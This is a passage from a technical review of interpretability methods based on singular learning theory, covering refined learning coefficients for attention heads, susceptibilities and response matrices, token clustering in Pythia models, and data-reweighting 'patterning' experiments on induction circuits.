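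Wang and colleagues interpret the rLLC on a narrower dataset as the information a head holds about the patterns in that dataset. The rise on code is awkward for this interpretation, because a head can't hold more information about some of its patterns than about all of them. The exact rLLC also can't be higher on code than on all the training text if the trained weights are at a minimum both for code and for everything else. If code makes up a share p of the training text, any change to the weights that raises the total loss by at most ε raises the loss on code by at most ε/p. The low-loss region for all text therefore fits inside a low-loss region for code, and dividing the tolerance by a constant doesn't affect the exponent.

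The estimate may be higher on code because the estimator works at a finite temperature, where steeper directions contribute more. If induction patterns were twice as common in code, they might raise the curvature in one direction from 2 to 4. On a quadratic loss with these settings (nβ/γ = 0.15), that direction's contribution would increase from about 0.12 to 0.19, even though the data would constrain no new direction. The conditions for the exact argument may also fail, since a network trained on general text is unlikely to be at a minimum for code. In either case, a higher value on code is good evidence that predictions on code depend more strongly on the head, but weaker evidence that the head stores more information about code.

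### How the multigram circuit came to light

The most ambitious result is the discovery of a previously undescribed circuit. It began with the observation that the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until around LM3, so any cooperation between the layers in predicting multigrams would probably start around then. Wang and colleagues suspected that this cooperation would displace simpler patterns that individual heads had already learned.

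To look for this, they trained a separate one-layer transformer and computed a data-refined LLC with its predictions as the target instead of the real next tokens. The loss was the KL divergence between the one-layer model's predictions and the two-layer model's. A one-layer model can learn only the simpler multigrams, so each head's rLLC should reflect how much the head encodes about those multigrams.

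Early in training, these curves resembled the ordinary rLLC curves. During LM3 they began to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 while still rising for the heads in layer 1. The fall was surprising because ablation suggested that the layer 0 heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training. The researchers guessed that these heads were giving up simple patterns to pass information to layer 1.

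The remaining evidence came from standard interpretability methods. Ablations at two checkpoints showed that some heads had changed roles. At step 8,500, removing head 0:7 did the most damage to predictions of short sequences that complete words such as "transient" and "transformation". By the end of training, those sequences were no longer among the most affected, and removing the head harmed many of the same bracket patterns as removing head 1:5. Other roles moved between layers. For example, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago" early in training, and head 1:0 did so later.

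Wang and colleagues then used path patching to test whether head 1:5 relied on the output of the layer 0 multigram heads. They ablated the layer 0 heads, recorded 1:5's output, and reran the intact model with only that output replaced by the recorded version, so that any damage had to pass through 1:5. On sentences with nested parentheses, this raised the loss, and the effect appeared at the point in training when they expected the change of roles. On sentences with unnested parentheses, it did some damage during LM4 but little by the end of training. Head 1:5 had apparently learned to close simple brackets without layer 0, but needed information from it to handle nested ones.

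Finally, they compared the heads' weights using K-composition scores, which measure how strongly the matrix that produces a later head's attention pattern reads, through its keys, from the part of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. The scores between multigram heads in the two layers fell during LM2 and rose together during LM4. Meanwhile, the scores between the layer 0 multigram heads and the induction heads fell.

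The evidence for this circuit is uneven. Path patching is direct evidence that 1:5 uses the layer 0 multigram heads to close nested brackets, but it removed those heads as a group, so it doesn't establish that 0:7 is the important one. The wider claim, that the multigram heads of both layers form one circuit, depends mostly on composition scores, which show that a connection is available but not that the model uses it. Hoogland described the geometric clue as the kind of observation that "can set you off", and he told Filan that the team still didn't fully understand the model.

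The decline in the estimate has another possible explanation. By the end of LM3, the two-layer model was learning things the one-layer model could not, so its weights were probably not at a minimum of this new loss. SGLD could then drift toward lower loss and reduce the estimate even if no head had forgotten anything. This drift could explain a general decline, but it doesn't obviously explain why the estimates fell so much more for the multigram heads in layer 0 than for those in layer 1. The problem doesn't affect the ablation and path-patching results.

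A useful control would ablate each head at every checkpoint and measure how far the predictions move from those of the one-layer model. If the ablation scores changed direction at the same time as the rLLCs, a method that takes less compute could have led to the same circuit.

### Comparison with curvature and ablation

Wang and colleagues compared the rLLC with three measures of curvature and three kinds of ablation.

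| Measure | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | Whole model and single heads | Found two stage boundaries but missed the one between LM2 and LM3; partly separated the types of head |
| Fisher trace | Whole model | Similar to the Hessian trace, but noisier |
| Hessian rank | Whole model | Depended heavily on the method of estimation; inconclusive |
| Zero, mean and resampling ablation | Single heads | Separated several types; identified 1:7 more clearly than 1:6 |

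The Hessian trace was the best of the curvature measures. In layer 0, it distinguished the current-token head and captured some of the previous-token heads' development. In layer 1, the separation was ambiguous, and head 1:6 could plausibly have been grouped with the multigram heads. The curves were noisy, so it was often hard to tell a real peak from a chance one. The curves on code were even noisier, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from them.

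The Fisher trace and the Hessian rank were tested only on the whole model, so these comparisons give no evidence about individual heads. Half the Hessian's rank is a lower bound on the exact learning coefficient, but estimating the rank in practice requires choosing how much curvature counts as nonzero. A fixed threshold of 500 and a threshold of 7% of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint gave different curves. The Hessian rank's failure may therefore come from the estimation method rather than from rank itself.

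The rLLC did better than the trace, but this doesn't show that it detects anything beyond curvature, because the two summarise curvature differently. The largest eigenvalue of the model's Hessian during training was about 5,000. One direction with that curvature adds as much to the trace as 5,000 directions with a curvature of 1. On a quadratic loss, it adds only 0.5 to the LLC estimate, while the 5,000 flatter directions together add about 326. A few sharply curved directions can therefore dominate the trace and make it noisy while hardly affecting the LLC. A fairer comparison would apply the estimator's formula for a quadratic loss to each head's eigenvalues. If that separated the types of head as well as the rLLC does, curvature would be enough to explain the result.

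Resampling ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text. At the end of training, it ranked the heads in almost the same order as the rLLC did. The Hessian trace also gave a similar order. Ablation generally takes less computation than the rLLC, so it may be the better choice for ranking heads in a finished network.

The two methods differed more over the course of training. Ablation showed more clearly that head 0:0 was unusual for much of training, while the rLLC gave a clearer sign that it would become a multigram head. The rLLC also made head 1:6 and the current-token head easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues consider the methods complementary and describe the LLC as a kind of ablation that disturbs weights instead of outputs.

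### Is the ordering reliable?

Nobody knows the true rLLC of any head in this model, so Wang and colleagues don't trust the absolute values of their estimates, but they do think the estimates rank the heads correctly. Exact methods can't yet check this ranking. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two parameters, far fewer than an attention head has. It also notes that, without known values for comparison, it is hard to tell whether SGLD has converged and resource-intensive to tune its settings.

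The ordering can be wrong even when the sampler works perfectly. Take two heads with quadratic losses, where A has 10 directions with a curvature of 100 and B has 100 directions with a curvature of 1. Their estimates depend on the ratio nβ/γ:

| nβ/γ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Limit of large values | 5 | 50 |

Wang and colleagues' ratio of 0.15 puts A and B in the right order in this example, but B appears only slightly more complex than A instead of ten times more. At a ratio of 0.01, the order reverses. Chen and Murfet observed in 2025 that studies of transformers, including Wang and colleagues', had varied the temperature only to choose a workable setting. Repeating the head measurements over a range of temperatures would show which parts of the ordering are stable.

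How far the weights move during sampling also affects what the rLLC measures. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. If the same happened in the two-layer model, the rLLC would measure how the loss responds to a large disturbance, as ablation does, and their agreement would be less surprising.

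### Choosing the parts in advance

Wang and colleagues treated each attention head as a component, which worked well because this model's known mechanisms line up with the boundaries between heads. The method does not indicate when a mechanism occupies part of one head and part of another.

The learning coefficient can also be restricted to a group of heads. When Wang and colleagues let both induction heads vary together, the heads' joint curve on code peaked as the main improvement in in-context learning ended. But searching every group would be impractical, since 16 heads form 120 pairs and 65,535 possible groups, and a larger model has far more. For the multigram circuit, researchers avoided this search by comparing the curves of individual heads, noticing which ones changed together, and then using other methods to look for a connection.

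Even when restricted to one component, the estimator returns only a total for the chosen weights. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) objects that SGLD-based estimates cannot locate the directions responsible for a low value. For example, a head's rLLC could fall by the same amount whether its values became simpler or its queries became more degenerate.

### Other seeds and other architectures

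Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of the model with different random seeds. Two of the four runs developed two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two developed one of each. The clusters from the original run mostly assigned heads in the new runs to the correct types, even though the heads appeared in different positions. The main mistakes were in layer 0, where the method confused a previous-token head with a current-token head in one run and failed to separate the current-token head in another.

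In some runs, the whole-network LLC showed no LM3 stage, although Hoogland and colleagues had seen one in all five of theirs. But the rLLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run, so they were a more consistent sign of this change than the whole-network LLC.

Four runs are still a small sample. *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?*, a forum post about the whole-network LLC, reports 20 training runs of a toy model of superposition with different seeds. Only about a quarter had the expected plateau followed by a jump in the effective rank of the weights. The LLC was higher at clean jumps than at random points in the same runs, but it also drifted about three times as much in a setting where no such transition occurred. The head measurements need a similar control, for example on heads whose function stays the same while the rest of the network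 changes.

Evidence from other architectures is sparse. The two-layer model has no MLP blocks, so its results cannot show whether an MLP block's rLLC reflects what the block does. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* observed heads specializing in a list-sorting task but measured only the whole network's LLC. The closest test is in Pythia-1B, where Ji and colleagues compared each component's estimated rLLC with the effect of zero-ablating it, for all 144 heads and MLP blocks at the final checkpoint. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

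## Can responses to shifts in the data separate components by function?

A head's rLLC is a single number, so heads with different functions can have the same value. Measuring it on computer code as well as general text distinguished two such heads, but one extra dataset covers only a small part of what a language model learns. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) uses much smaller shifts in the data, down to making one token slightly more common after a particular context. For each shift, it estimates how a component's expected loss would respond. This response is called a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that describes how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a weak field.

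Each component then has thousands of measured responses instead of one. If two heads contribute to the same computation, their responses should rise and fall together across the shifts. Baker and colleagues call the search for groups of components that respond together "structural inference".

### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Suppose an experimenter replaces a small share h of the training data with data from another source. Let L(w) be the loss on the original data, L′(w) the loss on the new source, and ΔL = L′ − L. The loss on the mixture is then L + hΔL. The shift therefore multiplies the localized posterior's density at each weight setting by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), up to normalisation, so settings that do relatively badly on the new data become less likely.

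Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, and write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the original posterior. After the shift, the average is

⟨φ⟩ₕ = ⟨φ exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩

When h is small, the exponential is about 1 − nβhΔL. Substituting this and dropping terms in h² gives

⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when they tend to be high together. The susceptibility is the change in the average per unit of h, divided by nβ:

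χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

With this formula, the response to any number of shifts can be computed from one set of samples from the original posterior. The response concerns the posterior around the existing weights, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of retraining on the new mixture.

For a component, φ is the rise in the overall loss above its trained value when only that component's weights vary. For a token in its context, ΔL is the loss on that token minus the overall loss. The susceptibility to a dataset is the average of its per-token susceptibilities.

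### A worked example

Imagine a dataset with only three tokens, A, B and C, all equally common. SGLD has drawn four settings of one head's weights.

| Setting | Rise in overall loss | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Disturbing this head makes A harder to predict, does not affect B and makes C slightly easier to predict. The rise in overall loss has a covariance of 0.05 with the loss on A, 0 with the loss on B, −0.0125 with the loss on C and 0.0125 with the overall loss. Subtracting the overall-loss covariance from each of the other three and reversing the sign gives susceptibilities of −0.0375 for A, +0.0125 for B and +0.025 for C.

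The approximation is accurate here. With nβ = 30, moving 1% of the data toward A should change the average rise in loss by 30 × 0.01 × (−0.0375), from 0.15 to about 0.1388. Reweighting the four settings exactly also gives 0.1388.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as expression, meaning that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one as suppression, meaning that the head makes it harder to predict. A and C fit this interpretation, but B also has a positive susceptibility even though the head has no effect on B. The formula compares each token with the average, so a token can have a positive value just because it depends on the head less than average.

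### How it relates to the refined LLC

The average of φ for a component is its rLLC estimate divided by nβ, so Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the rLLC as the data shift. This description is only approximate, because shifting the data affects the rLLC estimate by changing both the weights the sampler visits and the loss it averages. The susceptibility includes the change in the weights but keeps the original loss.

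To illustrate the difference, consider one weight with no spring, where the loss has curvature 2 on the training data and 4 on the new data. The change in the loss raises the rLLC at a rate of 0.5 per unit of h, while the change in the sampled weights lowers it at the same rate, so the rLLC stays at 1/2, as it must for any quadratic loss in one direction. The susceptibility, multiplied by (nβ)² to put it on the same scale, is −0.5. It is nonzero because predictions on the new data depend more steeply on the weight, which does not affect the learning coefficient.

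### The response matrix

Baker and colleagues arrange the measurements in a response matrix with one row per token in context and one column per head. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) demonstrates the idea on the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. Elliott and Murfet separated two regions of the grid with a wall, left both open to a third, and measured the covariance between single spins and the total spin of each region. Every spin they tested had its highest covariance, between about 25 and 41, with its own region. Covariances between spins and regions on opposite sides of the wall were 0 to 1.

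The grid also shows that the method depends on temperature. In a version with a small gap in the wall, a spin's covariance with its own half was at one point more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the temperature at which the spins start to align across the whole grid, the ratio fell toward 1 and the covariances no longer revealed the wall. Elliott and Murfet also knew where the regions were when they defined the totals. In a transformer, the researcher likewise supplies the division into attention heads.

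### Separating the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer model with 3 million weights. Several of the researchers had classified its heads in earlier studies. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including code, legal opinions, emails and mathematics problems. They standardised each head's responses and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on each layer separately. PCA finds the combination of heads whose responses vary most together, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

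| Principal component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Common to all heads; separates word starts and spaces from word endings |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Separates the induction circuit from the other heads |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

PC2 has positive weights on the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in layer 0, and on the two induction heads in layer 1. All the other heads have negative weights. The tokens at one extreme of PC2 are mostly in repeated sequences, which the induction circuit expresses, and those at the other are mostly word endings, which the remaining heads express.

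The same separation appeared in all four random seeds, even though the circuit occupied different heads each time. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so the method is very unlikely to have repeatedly picked the known groups by chance. This is stronger evidence about location than the clusters of rLLC curves, because grouping heads by the sign of PC2 required no choice about the number of clusters and the analysis needed only the final checkpoint.

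However, PCA did not show that the heads in the two layers work together. Baker and colleagues analysed the layers separately, then joined the two groups of heads themselves because both respond to repeated sequences. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) later put all 16 heads into one analysis, where PC2 had broadly positive weights in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1. The circuit's heads still stood out within each layer, but the signs of their weights no longer distinguished them from the other heads.

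PC3 is harder to interpret. Three of the five heads with positive weights are known to help match brackets. A fourth, 1:4, mostly handles verb phrases and patterns in web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest that some of these count loosely as brackets.

As a check, PCA was also run on each head's responses to whole datasets throughout training. The common component explained 85.78% of the variance. The next two explained 10.76% and 1.63%, and separated layer 1's multigram heads from its induction heads.

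### What all the heads have in common

PC1 gives nearly equal weight to every head, so it can't separate heads by function. All the method's information about individual heads comes from the remaining 4.66% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.86% in layer 1. PC2 accounts for about 39% of that remainder in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. The induction circuit's small share of the variance reflects how much the responses vary, not how much the circuit lowers the loss, so the circuit may still be important. But the small share makes the result more vulnerable to sampling error. Baker and colleagues found that the components changed little when they drew new tokens. The agreement between seeds is a better check because it also covers errors in the SGLD samples.

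Baker and colleagues connect PC1 with word segmentation. Finding the boundaries between words is one of the first problems a language model has to solve, and every head may contribute. The timing is compatible with this, since in the combined analysis of all 16 heads, PC1 already explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900, when the model had learned little beyond which tokens tend to follow each other. It explained 95.19% at the end of training.

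Part of PC1 could also come from the estimator. The covariance formula subtracts ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Baker and colleagues estimate ⟨φ⟩ from samples in which only the head's weights move, but they estimate ⟨ΔL⟩ from samples in which all the weights move. For a given token, ⟨ΔL⟩ is then the same for every head, so it adds the same pattern across tokens to every column of the matrix, multiplied by a positive number that depends on the head. PCA would find this pattern as a component common to all heads, whether or not the heads share a function. Computing both averages from samples in which only the head's weights move would show how much of PC1 remains.

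### Disagreement with ablation

If a head expresses a token, removing the head should make predictions of that token worse. Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with the effects of zero ablation for two heads, on code and on mathematics problems, and found almost no correlation. They present this as evidence that susceptibilities add new information. It also means that zero ablation, the most common intervention, doesn't confirm the token-by-token interpretation.

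The refined LLC did better on this test, ranking the 16 heads in almost the same order as resampling ablation. Loss geometry and ablation may give similar estimates of how much a head matters overall but different estimates of which tokens it matters for. The estimates may differ by token because ablation removes a head completely, whereas the sampler moves its weights only where the loss stays low. Other heads may also compensate for the missing one. PC1, the component common to all heads, could also hide a weaker agreement, and repeating the comparison without it would test that.

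Baker and colleagues also checked whether the sign of a susceptibility matches a head's direct effect on the output. They multiplied each head's output matrix by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores, and compared the result with the average susceptibility for each token. The relationship was very weak, and its direction varied between heads. So "expression" and "suppression" are names for the sign of a covariance, and the evidence so far doesn't show that they correspond to a head raising or lowering a token's probability.

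The measurements depend on a token's context in sensible ways, and not only on its identity. Head 0:0 has a positive susceptibility for "to" as an English word and a negative one when the same token is part of a typesetting command. Head 1:7 has a positive susceptibility for a slash in a web address and a negative one for a slash between alternatives, as in "saving/committing".

### How the pattern develops during training

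*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the same 16-head model through training. It uses UMAP, which plots points with many coordinates in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Each point is a token in context, and its coordinates are the susceptibilities of the 16 heads. The points form a long, thin shape, with PC1 running along its length.

The induction circuit appears as a thickening of this shape. Susceptibilities for repeated sequences were close to zero until about step 2,000, then changed slowly until a rapid phase began before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, PC2's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, and the tokens separated visibly from the rest. The timing agrees with the earlier measurements of the circuit's connections and attention patterns.

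Wang and colleagues also found a structure they had not been looking for, which they call the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and it is separate from the main body of points. The number of preceding spaces generally increases outward along the fin, in a few cases to several hundred. They conclude that the model has learned to count spaces, possibly using many heads at once, but they have no complete explanation of how it does so.

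The fin is the closest this work comes to discovery, but it is a group of tokens, and the weights responsible for it are unknown. The tokeniser may also have made it prominent by splitting runs of spaces into single tokens. To link the fin to a circuit, researchers would need to find the heads that respond most strongly to long runs of spaces, ablate them, and check that this impairs counting but not other predictions.

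### Programs with a known structure

In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested susceptibilities on programs whose internal structure is known exactly. They used the noisy simulator from *Programs as Singularities*, in which small errors in reading a program's table of rules stand in for changes to the weights. Their programs accept a string if it contains an A or a 0. They collected 38,019 simple programs that all give the right answers on a fixed set of test strings, so behaviour on those strings can't distinguish them.

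Some of the programs are separated, meaning that they send accepted and rejected inputs through different intermediate states, while others send both through the same states. Snikkers and colleagues proved that separation limits the rank of two blocks of the response matrix. One block has rows for accepted inputs and columns for rules on the "reject" side, and the other has rows for rejected inputs and columns for rules on the "accept" side. In a separated program, each block has a rank of at most 2, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same two patterns. The converse also held in the experiments, where only separated programs met this limit on both blocks.

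They proved a similar result for symmetry. If a program treats A and B exactly as it treats 0 and 1, swapping the corresponding rows and columns leaves its response matrix unchanged. They also constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect structure that the Hessian misses.

These results show most clearly that the responses can depend on how a program works, not just on what it outputs. A single learning coefficient could not contain this much detail. But the components here are the individual rules of a very small program, running on a simulator designed for this purpose, and these rules are much smaller units than attention heads.

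### Modes of the data distribution

For larger language models, researchers have worked mostly from the rows of the response matrix, grouping tokens that produce similar responses across the components. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains such groups using modes, patterns in the data distribution that Chen and Murfet defined mathematically. Next-token probabilities can be arranged in a table with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into context patterns and matching continuation patterns, ordered by strength.

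Gordon and colleagues give an example with three equally common contexts, C, N and E, that all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows C, a newline always follows N, and either can follow E. Suppose the two are equally likely after E. The strongest mode is common to all three contexts and both continuations. The other mode contrasts C and the capitalised word with N and the newline, and does not involve E.

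How strongly a token in context excites a pair of patterns is the product of the context's weight on one and the token's weight on the other. Leaving out constant factors, the products are:

| Context and next token | Common context, common token | Contrast context, contrast token | Common context, contrast token | Contrast context, common token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, capital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
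| N, newline | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| E, capital | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E, newline | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the products in its row of the table, minus a constant. The weight on each product is the network's response to that pair of patterns, which is the same for all tokens. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar rows and therefore similar susceptibilities. If the network doesn't respond to a pattern, tokens that differ only in that pattern also have similar susceptibilities.

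This account makes clusters plausible. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a simple cluster forms when its tokens share one dominant mode, with matching context and continuation patterns. But in their own example, a capital after C and a newline after N have the same values in both matching columns and differ only in the mixed columns. The sum is also exact for any complete set of patterns, because the susceptibility is linear in the shift, so the formula alone can't establish that these modes are the patterns the network uses. Nobody can compute the modes of real text in full, so the link between clusters and modes remains a hypothesis.

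### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets, using 32 components of Pythia-14M. They subtracted each token's average across components, which removes most of the response the components share. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer neighbours, and searched this network for clusters.

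A good cluster has low conductance, which is roughly the share of its members' links that lead outside. A group with a total link strength of 100, of which 10 leads outside, has a conductance of 0.1. The program starts a random walk from a random token, with a 0.1% chance of jumping back to that token at each step. It ranks the other tokens by how often the walk visits them, then looks for the cutoff at which the top-ranked tokens form the group with the lowest conductance. It discards starting points in the dense centre, where no good cut exists, and repeats the search on what remains.

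The search found 510 clusters with an average of 976 members. Many of them separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for italics, or opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Some form sequences, for example the successive parts of an HTML tag. A language model wrote the cluster labels and people reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

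To test whether the loss landscape matters, the team repeated the analysis without the loss in the sampling, so that only the spring and random noise moved the weights. This gave 288 clusters instead of 510, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. PC1 explained 87% of the variance, up from 71% with the real posterior. The posterior evidently adds information about differences between components.

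But the control changes the size of the disturbance as well as its shape. Without the loss constraining them, weights move much further in steep directions. A better control would use random noise that is smaller in directions where the Fisher information is large. If it recovered the same clusters, curvature would be enough to explain them. Ji and colleagues make a related criticism of work on billion-parameter models, where no one had separated these estimates from the Fisher information, a standard measure of a parameter's importance.

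### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Interpretability researchers use these features to find concepts in a model without specifying them beforehand. Autoencoders are based on activations, while susceptibilities are based on changes to the weights, so agreement between them would suggest that both detect real structure in the model.

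Gordon and colleagues used existing autoencoders for three layers of Pythia-70M, since none were available for Pythia-14M. They tested up to 30 examples from each cluster. A feature counted as active if its value at the chosen token was above a minimum and in the top tenth within a window of about 60 tokens. A cluster had a match if one of its leading features was active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The matching features were usually active in less than 5% of examples from other clusters.

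The team cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the 50.8% match rate, because several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster. A low match rate therefore wouldn't show that the unmatched clusters are spurious. Clusters made up of a single repeated token also match more easily, since many features respond to particular tokens. Testing random groups of identical tokens for matches, such as 200 commas from anywhere in the data, would show how many matches come from spelling alone.

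A match between a cluster and an autoencoder feature also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. A feature may be active on closing quotation marks, for example, without the model using it to predict anything. The strongest evidence would come from disturbing the components that respond most distinctively to a cluster and comparing the damage on that cluster with the damage on others. Until someone does this, the clusters are evidence that the network's responses distinguish many uses of tokens, but they don't identify which components make the distinctions.

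### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues then measured the conductance of the 510 clusters using susceptibilities from Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens, so the clusters are not peculiar to one small network. But each comparison uses the same tokens, so the conductance could be low because the larger models respond to the same patterns in the text, even if the components that process those patterns are organised differently.

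Searching for new clusters in the larger models was less successful.

| Weights in the model | Clusters | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

A more capable model presumably responds to more patterns, so the decline probably reflects a limit of the method. Sampling is harder with more weights, and distances between points become noisier with more components. Most clusters in the larger models also repeated patterns seen in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that each token may excite too many modes to fit into a single cluster, and that methods allowing overlapping patterns might recover more.

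Cost is a smaller obstacle. Each component needs its own SGLD samples, and Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to measure all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B at one checkpoint. They expect no fundamental barrier to measuring models with 10 billion weights, but doubt PCA alone will find interesting structure in models that large.

The largest application so far is to a reward model with 9 billion weights, which scores a chatbot's answers according to human preferences. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured how 74,508 training examples affect the model's expected loss on groups of benchmark questions, then inverted the calculation to choose how to reweight the examples, a technique from *Patterning* (2026). Because their φ is the loss on a benchmark and not the loss with one component free to vary, the response matrix has no columns for heads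 or MLP blocks. The matrix can show which training examples encourage a preference for long answers, but not where in the network that preference is.

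## Do interventions based on these measurements change the internal structure as predicted?

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, and intervention is a stronger test. If a measurement tracks the induction circuit, changing the training data based on it should make the circuit form earlier, later or not at all. Susceptibilities suit this test because each one estimates how a component's expected loss would change after a small shift in the data.

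George Wang and Daniel Murfet tested such interventions in *Patterning*, published in January 2026. Patterning, their name for the reverse of interpretability, means choosing an internal structure and then working out which training data would produce it.

### Inverting the response matrix

Arrange the response matrix χ so that each row is a component and each column a piece of training data. Let dh list small changes in how much each piece counts during training. To first order, and leaving out a constant factor, the components' expected losses change by

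dμ = χ dh

Patterning starts with a desired dμ and solves for dh. There is usually far more data than there are components, so many solutions exist. The smallest is

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that aren't square. If no change in the data can reach the target exactly, the formula gives the closest approach.

For example, suppose two heads respond to three kinds of text as follows:

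| | Code | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | 1 | −2 |

According to the formula, raising A's expected loss by 1 without changing B's requires adding 0.5 to the share of code and subtracting 0.5 from the share of stories. A's expected loss then changes by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and B's by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The procedure is to train a network, estimate the susceptibilities χ at its trained weights, choose a target, compute the new data weighting and train another network from scratch. The last step goes beyond the theory, because susceptibilities don't directly predict the effect of retraining.

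Elliott and Murfet also point out that the pseudo-inverse divides by the singular values of χ, so small errors in the weakest responses become large errors in the answer. If a singular value is 0.01 but is estimated as 0.005, its inverse doubles from 100 to 200. They recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r), where r is a small constant. With r = 0.0001, the two inverses become 50 and 40. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that the susceptibility estimates converge to the right values as the dataset grows, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the plain pseudo-inverse.

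### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

The first experiment used the two-layer language model and PC2, the principal component that separates the model's induction circuit from the other heads. Tokens with strongly negative PC2 values mostly continue repeated sequences. For a target along PC2, the formula reweights each token in proportion to its PC2 value.

Wang and Murfet used a cruder version. They applied a fixed multiplier to the loss on tokens with PC2 below −2, left the loss unchanged on tokens with PC2 above 0, and interpolated in between. They trained four models with each of four multipliers for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms.

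| Multiplier | Induction heads | PC2's share of variance (one seed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 (control) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than in the control | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The effect was in the predicted direction, and previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. As a side effect, suppressing the repeated sequences changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet compared one seed of each kind, and every reweighted model did worse on ordinary text than the control, including those with extra induction heads.

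### Did the measurement locate the circuit?

The experiment confirms that PC2 picks out tokens that matter for the circuit's formation, but it is much weaker evidence that PC2 identifies the right heads. Induction heads form because they lower the loss on repeated sequences. Multiplying that loss by zero removes the training signal that produces them, so any method that found the repeated sequences would probably have had the same effect, even if it misidentified every head. The circuit also forms in different heads in each seed, so the reweighting could not have targeted particular heads.

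A simple baseline would increase the weight of every token that completes a pair seen earlier in the text. Wang and Murfet didn't try this, and their only control was ordinary training. The omission matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, while finding repeated pairs takes almost none.

Other experiments suggest that simpler changes can be effective. Wang and Murfet edited training text by hand instead of calculating a reweighting. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, the "spacing fin" in the plot of token susceptibilities lost its shape. When they expanded half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a similar fin grew for brackets.

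*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples most influenced induction heads. Highly repetitive text, mostly LaTeX and XML, sped up their formation. Synthetic text with similar patterns did the same in models of several sizes. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) has a design closer to the missing baseline. It replaces a small share of natural text with snippets that exercise copying, while keeping total computation equal. Signs of induction in a network's attention don't establish that the network relies on induction, as the paper's title implies. This also applies to patterning, because Wang and Murfet identified the new heads by their attention patterns and did not report ablating them.

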